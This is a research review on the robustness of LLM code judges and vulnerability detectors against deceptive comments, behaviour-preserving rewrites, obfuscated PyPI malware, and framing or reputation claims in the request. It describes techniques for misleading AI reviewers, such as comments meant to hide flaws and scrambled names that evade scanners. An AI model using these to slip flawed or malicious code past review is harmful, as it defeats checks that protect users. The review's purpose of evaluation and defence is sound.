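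The method also made the judge worse on unaltered programs. The share of correct programs it accepted fell from 79.7% to 63.8%, and its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. An incorrect expected output or a mistake in tracing the code is enough to make a correct program look faulty. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) cites similar results from Jin and Chen, in which models systematically rejected correct Python and more detailed prompts could make the problem worse.

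### What newer judges add

The six judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and they performed poorly even without added comments. GPT-4o accepted between 37% and 44% of the incorrect programs, depending on the language. Current models are much better at this. Mahmud gave twelve models 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified 97.4% of the modules correctly. GPT-4.1, from 2025, classified 69.7% correctly and rejected more than half of the correct modules.

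A judge that is right 97% of the time probably has fewer uncertain cases in which a comment could change its verdict. Mahmud removed comments that hinted at the answer and did not test their effect, so this is only an expectation. No published study seems to have repeated Moon's six changes on 2026 models.

The closest work is *Bias in the Loop*, by Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026). They asked judges which of two pieces of code was better, leaving the code alone but adding cues to the request, such as appeals to authority and irrelevant distractions. Several cues moved judges towards the option the wording favoured, which improved accuracy when that option was right and lowered it when it was wrong. The largest change for their GPT-based judge was in a task about choosing unit tests, where a distraction lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. Because the cues were in the prompt rather than the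 code, and the other judges were small Qwen models, the study shows that the general problem persisted after Moon's experiment but not how large it is in the best current models. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that changing the names in code also sometimes changes models' conclusions about it.

### A hundred vulnerable programs

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested vulnerability detectors, and used more recent models. Thornton, a security professional, wrote 100 short programs, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. Each contained one vulnerability, and the set covered 91 different types. The code stayed identical while the comments varied across eight conditions:

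- no comments
- accurate comments that pointed out the flaw
- neutral comments that did not mention security
- comments that subtly misdescribed the code
- comments designed to make a reviewer overlook the flaw
- three more elaborate kinds of deceptive comment, on 30 of the programs only

Eight models reviewed the programs in 9,366 evaluations. Thornton's main comparison is between the bare code and the comments designed to hide the flaw:

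| Model | Found without comments | Found with deceptive comments | Programs caught only without them | Programs caught only with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
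| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The share of missed vulnerabilities changed by between −5 and +4 points. No model's change was significant under McNemar's test (smallest *p* = 0.219). The differences between models were far larger than the effect of the comments on any one model.

Detection rates were only slightly higher with the more elaborate comments when Thornton compared the same 30 programs with and without them. The comments had at first seemed to backfire, with detection rates 2 to 11 points above the models' scores on bare code, because Thornton had applied them only to the first 30 of the 100 programs in the set. Those 30 were easier and included no Java, the language with the lowest detection rate. Without comments, the commercial models caught 98.0% of them, against 90.5% of the other 70.

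That comparison can't rule out a modest harmful effect either. Even a model that caught all 30 programs could have a true miss rate above 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

With an ordinary prompt, the commercial models had 14 new misses after the deceptive comments were added. They had only 4 with a prompt to treat comments as untrusted, and 10 with a prompt that required a fixed procedure for tracing data through the program. Thornton suggests that the procedure distracted the models from flaws it did not cover, such as logic errors.

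### Removing comments and adding tool findings

Thornton found that deleting comments before review, as a defence against misleading ones, made weaker models detect fewer flaws. DeepSeek Chat detected 93% of the flaws with the deceptive comments in place and 89% after their removal, and Sonar Pro fell from 92% to 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 3 points and GPT-5.2 by 4. Thornton attributes the declines to weaker models depending on the context that comments provide.

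The evidence for this is weak. Removing the comments restores the bare programs, so DeepSeek's loss is the same four-point gap that was not significant in the main comparison. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 also scored 2 to 3 points higher on the stripped programs than on the bare ones, even though the text should have been the same. Random variation or a different mix of programs can evidently move these scores by nearly as much as DeepSeek's loss. The comments in this test were also deceptive, so removing them took away little useful context.

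Studies of honest comments support the idea better. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models in *CodeJudgeBench* to pick the correct one of two solutions. The solutions were written by other models, which had included comments. Removing these comments lowered average accuracy across twelve judges from 70.3% to 69.3%. Ten judges got worse and two improved. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), models repaired more bugs when they could see comments, even if they had been trained without them. Honest comments therefore seem to help a little with judging and more with repair.

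Comments may not help people judge code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers assessed statements about what a function guarantees when it finishes. Comments did not improve their accuracy overall. Programmers were less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones, and more confident with incomplete comments than with none.

Thornton got the best results by adding information instead of removing it. Thornton first ran static analysis tools on each program, then gave the models the findings to check. Detection rose to 96.9%, and the models caught 27 of the 57 flaws they had previously missed. Reviewing each program twice, once with comments and once without, gave 96.1% but doubled the computation. When warned about suspicious comments, the models still missed all 57, presumably because comments had not caused those misses.

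However, the 96.9% figure overstates how well the method works. Thornton had used static analysis tools to confirm every vulnerability in the set, so a reviewer who accepted all the tools' findings would have missed nothing. On ordinary code, such tools miss many flaws and raise many false alarms. The experiment did not measure false alarms because it included no safe programs.

### Why the results differ

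Part of the difference probably comes from the task. Many of the flaws in Thornton's experiment have a recognisable form, such as user input pasted into an SQL command, and a model that has learned the pattern can spot it regardless of the comment beside it. To judge a contest program, a model has to work out what an unfamiliar algorithm does and compare that with the problem statement. This makes the verdict less certain, so a comment can affect it more.

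In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) found large effects on another task with no familiar pattern to recognise, asking 17 models to predict the output of Python programs. When the models answered directly, false descriptive comments lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 points, or 24% of their normal scores. Answering step by step reduced the relative loss to 15%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, lost only about 3 points.

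Telling a model to ignore comments helped much only when it also reasoned step by step. On one set of problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% without misleading comments and 39.7% with them, and the instruction raised the lower score to 41.8%. When the model answered step by step, the same instruction raised its score with misleading comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still 10 points below the 92.1% it scored without them.

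Thornton's results also include a detail that fits this explanation. Only one program had a deceptive comment that fooled several models. Its flaw was in a multi-step permission check, and a reviewer has to reason through the steps to find it because no single line reveals it. One program is weak evidence, but a test with many flaws of this kind might have produced a larger effect.

Most of Thornton's commercial models are newer than Moon's judges, and newer models may well be more robust, but age can't explain the gap between two closely related Llama models. Thornton's three open models all date from 2024. The detection rate of one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, changed by a single point, while in Moon's experiment a comment declaring the code correct moved Llama 3.1 70B by 24.7 points.

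The design of Thornton's test also made any effect of the comments harder to see. The programs were short and self-contained, and most commercial models already found over 90% of the flaws. Every program was vulnerable, so a comment that made a model more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. In Moon's experiment, comments that misdescribed the task made judges stricter, which would have counted as a gain if the test had contained only incorrect programs.

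The scoring may also have hidden some harm. A reply counted as a detection if it contained any of a list of keywords for the flaw, so a model that repeated a comment's mention of the flaw could get credit. This error can only inflate the scores with comments, because without them the model has no comment to repeat. It therefore doesn't cancel out, although Thornton argues that such errors do because the keyword list is the same with and without comments. A check of 14 replies to the elaborate comments found one such case, but that sample is too small to show how common the error is.

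Thornton also wrote all the comments in advance and did not adapt them to any model. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), in its summary of related research, describes text tailored to particular detectors that changed verdicts where Thornton's fixed comments did not.

Individual verdicts can change even when the average stays stable. With comments added, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 missed 12 flaws that it had found in the bare code and found 17 that it had missed there, so 29% of its verdicts changed. Llama changed 23% of its verdicts and Qwen 22%. Across the five commercial models, 27 of 473 verdicts (5.7%) changed.

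It is unclear how many of these flips the comments caused, because Thornton ran each combination only once, at a setting that allows some randomness. Thornton argues that the best models' verdicts hardly vary from run to run at that setting. If so, the comments caused most of the flips in those models, even though gains and losses balanced. Mahmud's data suggest that verdicts vary more than that. Three commercial models judged the same Verilog modules five times each, at a more random setting, and gave five identical verdicts on 93% to 94% of them. Two runs on the same module would then disagree roughly 2% to 4% of the time. The task and models were different, but that much noise would account for about half of the flips in Thornton's commercial models.

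For the open models, nobody has measured the background rate of flips, and so many flips make a real shift hard to detect. With 29 changed verdicts, McNemar's test reaches the usual 0.05 threshold only if at least 21 of them go in the same direction. A split of 20 to 9 would not have been significant, so the deceptive comments could have made DeepSeek-Coder-V2 miss a net 11 more of the 100 vulnerabilities without the test detecting it.

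## Experiments that rename, pad and restructure the code

A tool can delete comments before a classifier reads a file, but the program still needs names, branches and loops. Researchers have rewritten these in equivalent ways to test whether the classifier's verdict stays the same. The more informative tests also include the repaired version of each vulnerable function, to check whether the verdict changes when the vulnerability is fixed.

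### Training on altered code

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six fine-tuned language models that were among the best on a public leaderboard. Such models could correctly label up to 70% of C functions as vulnerable or safe.

Earlier researchers had found that renaming identifiers or inserting unexecuted statements in the test functions made detectors perform worse. Making the same kind of edit to the training functions recovered much of the loss. The detectors may have learned to ignore irrelevant edits in general, or they may only have adapted to that particular kind.

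To find out which, Risse and Böhme took 11 behaviour-preserving changes and, for each one, measured performance in three situations:

- They trained a detector on ordinary functions and tested it on changed ones.
- They made the same change to the training and test functions.
- They made one change to the training functions and a different change to the test functions.

Training the detectors on the same change used to test them recovered 69.0% of the lost performance on one dataset and 66.2% on the other. Training on a different change made the loss larger, by an average of 30.2% and 77.5% respectively. The detectors had learned to handle only the change in their training data. A developer who trains and tests a detector on renamed code will therefore overestimate how stable it is.

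Risse and Böhme also built VulnPatchPairs, a set of 26,200 C functions. Half are labelled vulnerable, and the other half are the same functions after a repair. Detectors trained on ordinary data scored below 50% on average, which is worse than guessing. The repair removed the flaw but left most of the text unchanged, so the detectors' predictions were based on something other than the flaw.

However, the labels in this set are poor. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked 50 of the functions labeled vulnerable by hand and found that only 36% were. Developers had often changed the others for unrelated reasons, or to keep them consistent with a repair elsewhere. If 36% is right for the whole set and every repaired function is safe, a perfect detector would score 68%, so bad labels can't fully explain a score below 50%. Bad labels may explain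 why the detectors learned so little, because their training data came from a collection in which Ding and colleagues found only 24% of the "vulnerable" labels correct.

### Scoring vulnerable and repaired functions in pairs

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only function that a security fix changed, or if the public record of the vulnerability pointed to it. In hand checks, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. They used older code for training and newer code for testing, and they removed duplicates. In one earlier dataset, 18.9% of the test functions were exact copies of training functions.

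StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, had an F1 score of 68.26% on an older dataset but 3.09% on PrimeVul. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable.

PrimeVul also introduced paired scoring. The detector judges a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and there are four possible results:

| Vulnerable version | Repaired version | Result |
|---|---|---|
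| Flagged | Cleared | The detector distinguishes them correctly |
| Flagged | Flagged | It reacts to something the versions share, or always flags |
| Cleared | Cleared | It misses the flaw |
| Cleared | Flagged | It has them backwards |

A detector that flags every function gets half the individual functions right but none of the pairs. Random guessing on each function gets a quarter of the pairs right, and GPT-4 did no better than that on PrimeVul's pairs, even when it reasoned step by step.

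Later work qualifies these results. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, trained five small models on PrimeVul's natural mix, in which about 3% of functions are vulnerable. The models labelled almost every function safe, and their average recall was below 10%. After training on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, they caught 75.3% of the vulnerable functions in the main test set and labelled 73.5% of the safe ones safe. StarCoder2 was not among these models, but the same imbalance may have contributed to its 3% score.

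Many small models also can't tell some pairs apart, because they can read only 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) and ignore the rest of a function. Li and colleagues found that 1,473 of 5,480 PrimeVul pairs, or 27%, were identical after this cut, so such a model could give the two functions different verdicts only by chance.

How researchers present the pairs also matters. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, shows the model both versions together and has it label each one. The model can then compare them and look for the repair, which a detector in ordinary use cannot do because it has only one version.

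Newer models still struggle when they also have to explain the flaw. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 114 real vulnerabilities, each paired with its repair and shown with the surrounding code. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 got fewer than 30% of the pairs right. The test is stricter than PrimeVul's because a model that flagged the vulnerable version for the wrong reason got no credit.

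### Four ways to restructure a function

Li and colleagues also tested models on four changes that alter the structure of code without altering its behaviour. Simple examples look like this:

| Change | Before | After | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate a condition and swap its branches | `if (ok) use(x); else stop();` | `if (!ok) stop(); else use(x);` | 15.8% |
| Reverse a comparison | `a < b` | `b > a` | moderate |
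| Convert a loop | `for` | `while` | moderate |
| Split a compound condition | `if (a && b) f();` | `if (a) { if (b) f(); }` | 1.3% |

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions flagged and the share of safe functions cleared. They attribute the large first drop to swapping branches, which puts unrelated statements between steps that used to be close together. The models, they say, then have trouble following data over the longer distance.

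Two features of the experiment may have added to the drop. The researchers changed one place at a time, so a function with ten suitable places produced ten altered versions, and 23,144 functions became 48,182. Long functions with many branches therefore count for more in the altered set, and these may be harder to judge even before they are altered. Swapping branches can also push the flawed lines past a small model's 512-token limit. The model would then miss the flaw because those lines were cut off, not because it misunderstood the code.

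One small model, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average across the four changes. Li and colleagues credit its original training, which included contrastive learning, a method that teaches a model to represent different versions of the same input in similar ways. They did not retrain UniXcoder without that step, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

Such a small drop doesn't show that UniXcoder understands the code. Before any edits, it missed 22% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 28% of the safe ones. On newer functions from other sources, it missed 41% of the vulnerable ones, and only about one in fifteen of its warnings was correct. Another model, CodeLlama-13B, flagged all of the newer functions when simply asked whether each was vulnerable. If it also flagged every edited function, its drop would be zero.

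The 0.1% is also an average, so flips in opposite directions may cancel out. A paired test would show whether the stable verdicts change when somebody repairs the flaw.

Names mattered less than structure in these experiments. Li and colleagues replaced variables, parameters and text strings with placeholders such as `VAR0`, and balanced accuracy fell by an average of only 1%. The models flagged less code overall, raising fewer false alarms but missing more vulnerabilities. However, replacing strings can change what a program does, and in C, a string that controls how data is printed can be part of a vulnerability.

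Formatting had a larger effect on PDBERT, the best of the small models, which lost about 6.9% when the researchers removed the line breaks it had been trained to expect. Using the same formatting in training and in use would avoid this loss. In C, removing line breaks is safe only if the code contains no `//` comments or preprocessor instructions, since both end at the line break.

### Giving the classifier only part of the program

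Developers can remove irrelevant text before a model judges the code, instead of training the model to ignore it. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that uses two language models and a program-analysis tool. The first model writes a search query, which the tool uses to find paths along which dangerous data might travel. The tool then collects the statements that affect those paths into a shorter piece of code, called a slice, and the second model judges the slice.

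Slices contain no comments, so deleting comments from the original code changed nothing. Other edits did affect the results. On 40 vulnerable and 40 safe PrimeVul functions, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version | Vulnerable functions found, of 40 | Safe functions flagged, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 0 |
| Parameters renamed at random | 19 | 0 |
| Unexecuted code added | 13 | 0 |
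| Code moved into a separate function | 27 | 13 |

Moving the code into a new function made the classifier flag it much more often. Recall rose from 45% to 67.5%, while precision fell from 100% to 67.5%. Lekssays and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the changes in general, but on PrimeVul it appeared only with this one. At least 22 of the 80 verdicts must have changed, but accuracy fell by only 5 points and the F1 score rose.

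Renaming parameters was almost harmless on PrimeVul, but it cut recall from 95.3% to 69.8% on SVEN, a hand-checked dataset that the developers had not used for training. On the same dataset, adding unexecuted code cut recall to 62.8%, but overall accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.2% because the classifier also raised fewer false alarms.

It is surprising that unexecuted code mattered at all, since slicing is meant to leave out irrelevant statements. Lekssays and colleagues describe editing the slices directly. If so, the analysis tool could not discard the added code, and the full system might be more stable than it appears from these figures.

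### Changing the code around a fixed flaw

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of a flaw would survive changes to the rest of the program. They used 100 programs, covering five types of weakness, from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small artificial programs with known flaws. The programs normally contain comments and function names that reveal the flaws, so they removed these hints.

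They then applied 26 kinds of behaviour-preserving change, including renaming variables and inserting dead code, but did not change the lines that caused each flaw. Every altered program had to compile, and two researchers checked that it still behaved the same way. Five programs failed these checks at first, and the researchers revised them.

Ten models each gave a verdict and named the root cause, and GPT-5 compared each stated cause with the correct one. The researchers counted a detection only if both the verdict and the cause were right. On that basis, the average F1 score fell by 26.7 points, from 53.5% to 26.8%. When the prompt named the type of weakness to look for, it fell by 14.5 points, from 62.0% to 47.5%.

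These figures combine verdicts and explanations. A model loses credit if it stops flagging a flawed program, or if it still flags the program but attributes the flaw to the wrong line. Lu and colleagues did not publish verdict scores for the altered programs, so we don't know how much of the loss came from each kind of error.

They did separate correct verdicts from correct explanations on the 114 real vulnerabilities, which they had not altered. For leading models such as Grok-4, the F1 score was about 60% to 65% for verdicts alone, but fell to 29% to 50% when the explanation also had to be right. Across all ten models, 30.3% of the correct verdicts came with wrong reasoning. The share was 34.6% with the ordinary prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the weakness. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function, but its explanation identified a harmless statement as the problem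 and described the line with the real flaw as good practice.

Surface edits to code the models had understood probably don't explain the whole loss on Juliet. The suite has been public for years, so the models may have seen the original programs and their answers in training, and rewriting the programs would make them harder to recognise. Lu and colleagues also don't make clear whether the models received the original programs with or without the revealing comments and names. If the hints were still there, removing them would account for some of the loss. The paper reports one result for all 26 changes together, so readers can't tell which changes caused the loss.

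### How the explanations go wrong

To classify the errors, Lu and colleagues examined 400 explanations by hand. They came from the real vulnerabilities and repairs, not the altered Juliet programs. The researchers identified 12 kinds of failure in four classes:

- *Focus.* The model examines code that has nothing to do with the flaw.
- *Structure and meaning of the code.* The model loses track of where data goes, misjudges which statements run, or misunderstands what happens within one function or between several.
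- *Logic.* The model ignores evidence against its conclusion, treats an incidental feature as the cause, starts from a false assumption or contradicts itself.
- *Generation.* The model invents details, builds an implausible attack from weak clues or pads its answer with generalities.

GPT-5 then sorted 2,846 flawed explanations into these categories, and its labels agreed fairly well with the human ones. Errors about the code and errors of logic were the most common in every model. In 109 cases, for example, DeepSeek-V3 ignored contrary evidence, such as an existing check that made the code safe. Models invented details less often, and Grok-4 did so in 21 cases.

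One kind of logical error, mistaking an incidental feature for the cause of a flaw, is similar to the problem of inert text. A model that makes this error will misjudge the code when an edit separates the feature from the flaw.

### Malicious packages with scrambled names

Scanners for malicious packages often have to judge code that attackers have scrambled to make it hard to read. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on two sets of packages from PyPI, the main public registry for Python. One set had 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless packages. The other had 1,041 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages, which the researchers had put through a program that replaces names with random strings, encodes text and rearranges the control flow.

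Their own scanner, IntelGuard, extracts code that performs sensitive operations, such as running commands or opening network connections, and a language model describes what this code does. IntelGuard then looks up similar attacks in a library of security reports and gives the experts' reasoning about them to the model that makes the decision. SocketAI also uses language models, but without such a library. SAP-RF is a conventional machine-learning classifier that uses measured features, including how random the names look.

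The accuracy figures below come from the paper, and the error rates follow from its other results:

| Scanner | Accuracy before and after | Malicious packages missed | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | 99.0% → 96.5% | 1.5% → 2.7% | 0.5% → 4.3% |
| SocketAI | 90.3% → 84.1% | 12.9% → 12.6% | 6.5% → 19.2% |
| SAP-RF | 89.0% → 65.8% | 20.7% → 53.1% | 1.4% → 14.9% |
| GuardDog (fixed rules) | 87.3% → 88.1% | 17.8% → 21.2% | 7.6% → 2.4% |
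| Bandit4Mal (fixed rules) | 28.7% → 54.8% | 52.1% → 35.3% | 90.6% → 55.4% |

SAP-RF lost 23.2 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to random 32-character names, which moved its measurements far outside the range it had learned, although the programs still called the same dangerous functions. The results fit this explanation, since the classifier became worse on both malicious and harmless packages.

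SocketAI lost 6.2 points on the scrambled code, nearly all of it because it flagged more harmless packages. This suggests that it treated scrambled code as suspicious in itself. The researchers instead attribute the loss to missing clues, such as a function openly named `execute_backdoor`. That explanation fits the error rates less well, because losing such clues should have made SocketAI miss more malicious packages, and it missed about the same share as before.

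IntelGuard lost 2.5 points. According to Guo and colleagues, its descriptions focus on operations, so they barely change when the names do. In their example, the description of a scrambled program had a similarity of 0.93 to the original description (1 is identical), compared with 0.42 for the code. Even so, the share of harmless packages that IntelGuard flagged rose about eightfold.

Bandit4Mal improved by 26 points, but only from much worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing. Guo and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to a rise in false positives from 11.44% to 55.45%, but the first figure is inconsistent with their own tables. These show that the tool wrongly flagged 906 of the 1,000 ordinary harmless packages, so its false positive rate fell from 90.6% to about 55%. Bandit4Mal flags any web address in a package, so encoding the text may have hidden many harmless addresses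 from its rules.

Without IntelGuard's library, language models erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini missed 84.9% of the scrambled malicious packages, and its accuracy dropped from 97.0% to 52.8%. GPT-4o flagged 62.1% of the scrambled harmless packages. Suspicion of scrambled code may be reasonable on a real registry, where honest authors have less reason to scramble their code, but the researchers had scrambled the harmless packages as well as the malicious ones.

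### Which changes move verdicts most

No kind of change is consistently the most disruptive. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, swapping branches did far more damage than masking names, but on SVEN, renaming parameters reduced LLMxCPG's recall more than moving code into a new function did. The form of the new names may also matter, since a short placeholder like `VAR0` is common in ordinary code, unlike a random string of 32 characters.

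The direction of the effect also varies. Masked names and unexecuted code mostly made vulnerability detectors flag less code. Scrambling made the three learned package scanners flag more harmless packages, while random names in Moon's experiment tended to make correctness judges more lenient. Moving code into a separate function raised LLMxCPG's recall on PrimeVul and lowered it on SVEN. A developer therefore can't correct for these effects by making a detector uniformly stricter or more lenient.

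Comparisons between studies are rough because, as Kaniewski and colleagues found, researchers often use their own datasets, measures and ways of dividing the data. Safer comparisons within single studies show that accuracy on unaltered code does not reliably predict stability. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than SocketAI on ordinary packages and far less accurate on scrambled ones. SAP-RF and GuardDog were within two points of each other on unaltered code and 22 points apart on altered code. *SoK*, a survey of security in AI coding tools that includes new experiments, also reports cases in which higher accuracy may go with weaker robustness (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

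The Juliet scores vary in the same way. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69.1% to 22.9% and Grok-4 from 69.2% to 23.6%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 75.0% to 57.8%. All three reason at length before answering, so that can't explain the difference. When the prompt named the weakness, Gemini and Grok-4 fell much less, from 96.0% to 80.0% and from 92.8% to 72.6% respectively, so a stability figure measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

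## Experiments that attach claims about the author or the code

Code usually reaches a reviewer with other text around it, such as the author's name, a description of the change or a report from another tool. Researchers can vary this text without changing the code, so they don't have to prove that an edit preserved the program's behaviour. If the verdict changes by more than the classifier's normal variation between runs, the surrounding text caused the change. Deleting comments doesn't prevent this, because the text is outside the source file.

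### Reputation, task framing and earlier verdicts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight models as vulnerability detectors. Five were open models from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, and the other three were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and the repaired version of each, plus 1,242 Java and 970 Python samples that were all vulnerable.

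The researchers varied three parts of the request:

- *Author reputation.* The request credited the code to a respected author or to an inexperienced one.
- *Task framing.* The request stressed either the benefit of clearing safe code or the harm of missing a flaw. In a second version, it asked the model either to confirm that the code followed security rules or to look for violations.
- *Earlier verdicts.* The request reported that the code had passed or failed an automated check.

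Each part had two wordings, and each wording had a reassuring and an alarming form. A neutral request served as the baseline.

Shahriar and colleagues measured susceptibility as the gap in recall between the reassuring and alarming forms, divided by the model's recall with the neutral request. It averaged 33.2% for task framing, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for author reputation. Dividing by neutral recall exaggerates the effect on models that find few flaws. A 10-point gap is 11% of a recall of 90% but 33% of a recall of 30%. Of the 144 gaps, 133 were statistically significant under McNemar's test.

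The framing of the request shifted every model's answers in the expected direction. When the request stressed the benefit of clearing safe code, recall on the C and C++ functions was on average 25 points lower than with a neutral request. Llama 3.3 found 46 of the 435 vulnerable functions, down from 227. Stressing the harm of missing a flaw left average recall almost unchanged.

The other claims had less predictable effects. The open models and Gemini flagged more code when the request described the author as inexperienced. GPT-5.2 found more flaws when the request attributed the code to a security expert, and fewer when it included a claim that an earlier check had found the code vulnerable. A reputation for writing efficient code, which is unrelated to security, changed the open models' recall by 24 points on average, compared with 18 for a reputation in security.

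Claude's recall barely changed with the author's reputation in security, but 27 of its 435 verdicts did. It flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when they were attributed to the junior author and 15 only when they were attributed to the expert. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite effects that cancel out. Some of these flips may be random. The researchers measured how much recall varied between runs but did not report how often individual verdicts changed.

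Claims affected classification more for flaws that take reasoning to detect, such as division by zero, than for flaws with a recognisable form, such as freeing the same memory twice. The average gap was 17.0 points against 8.6 for author reputation, and 16.8 against 10.5 for earlier verdicts. The two groups barely differed when the request stressed benefits or harms, which affected both by about 25 points. On the whole, this fits the comment experiments, where a claim has most influence when the model is unsure.

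The reply format may have made the models less sure than they needed to be. The prompt required an immediate verdict, followed by an explanation of at most ten words. The researchers acknowledge that this limit may have constrained the models' reasoning. In CodeCrash, step-by-step answers reduced the effect of false comments, and they might have done the same here.

Direct pressure from a user can change even more verdicts. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, asked models to find code smells, which are signs of poor design. Leading prompts changed up to 72% of the verdicts, although the code stayed the same.

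### Threshold and discrimination

Recall can fall because the classifier has become worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code, which is a loss of *discrimination*, or because it requires more evidence before flagging anything, which is a higher *threshold*. Signal detection theory provides a way to separate the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of jury instructions about reasonable doubt, which affect how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

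Suppose a classifier reviews 100 vulnerable and 100 safe programs, first with a neutral request and then with a reassuring claim attached to every program:

| | Neutral request | Reassuring claim |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Correct verdicts, of 200 | 120 | 119 |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The classifier misses 14 more vulnerable programs, but it also wrongly flags 13 fewer safe ones.

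The theory assumes that the classifier gives each program a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The scores of vulnerable programs form one bell curve and those of safe programs another, with the same spread. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false positive rate})$$

Here $z(p)$ is a normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. With the neutral request, $d' = 0.253 - (-0.253) \approx 0.51$. With the reassuring claim, $d' = -0.100 - (-0.613) \approx 0.51$. The curves are as far apart as before, but the threshold has risen by about 0.36 standard deviations. If recall had fallen to 0.46 while the false positive rate stayed at 0.40, $d'$ would have dropped to 0.15, indicating a loss of discrimination.

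The position of the threshold has its own formula:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{recall}) + z(\text{false positive rate})\,]$$

A negative $c$ means the classifier is biased towards flagging code. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to language models' decisions about when to act.

In the data from Shahriar and colleagues, recall and the false positive rate moved together. Across 48 combinations of model, claim and wording, each extra point of recall came with 0.994 extra points of false positives. Precision mostly stayed close to 50%, on a set in which half the functions were vulnerable. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an explicit earlier verdict illustrate this, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated from the published rates:

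| Earlier verdict | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 61.1% | 51.3% | 54.4% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| None | 73.1% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Vulnerable | 89.2% | 83.7% | 51.6% | 0.26 | −1.11 |

The earlier verdict changed recall by 28 points but left discrimination almost exactly where it was.

However, the models discriminated very poorly to begin with. A $d'$ of 0.26 means that a classifier shown a vulnerable function next to a safe one would pick out the vulnerable one only about 57% of the time. Llama 4 was worse, flagging 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of the repaired ones with the neutral request. If a model can't tell two groups apart, anything that changes its verdicts will change them about equally in both. The near-perfect match between recall and false positives is therefore partly due to the difficulty of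 the PrimeVul pairs. The Java and Python samples include no safe code, so they can't be used to measure discrimination. False claims might reduce discrimination in a model that is good at it, but this experiment could not have detected that.

If the two bell curves have different spreads, $d'$ can change even when only the threshold moves. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal spreads in all three models it tested on factual questions. The theory still seems to work as an approximation. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether an AI had written a text, and changed the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. This moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons and left discrimination roughly the same. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the prompt stated.

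### When a moved threshold is reasonable

A reviewer who can't fully analyse the code should flag more of it when flaws are common or when missing one would do serious harm. Both are reasons to lower the threshold for flagging, but neither changes how well the reviewer can tell flawed code from sound code, so a threshold shift is not in itself a sign of bias.

This matters most for framing, the largest effect that Shahriar and colleagues found. They regard the two requests about benefits and harms as equivalent because both ask for the same task. But one mentions the harm from false alarms and the other the harm from a missed flaw. If a model flags less code when the request mentions only false alarms, it may be doing what the request implies.

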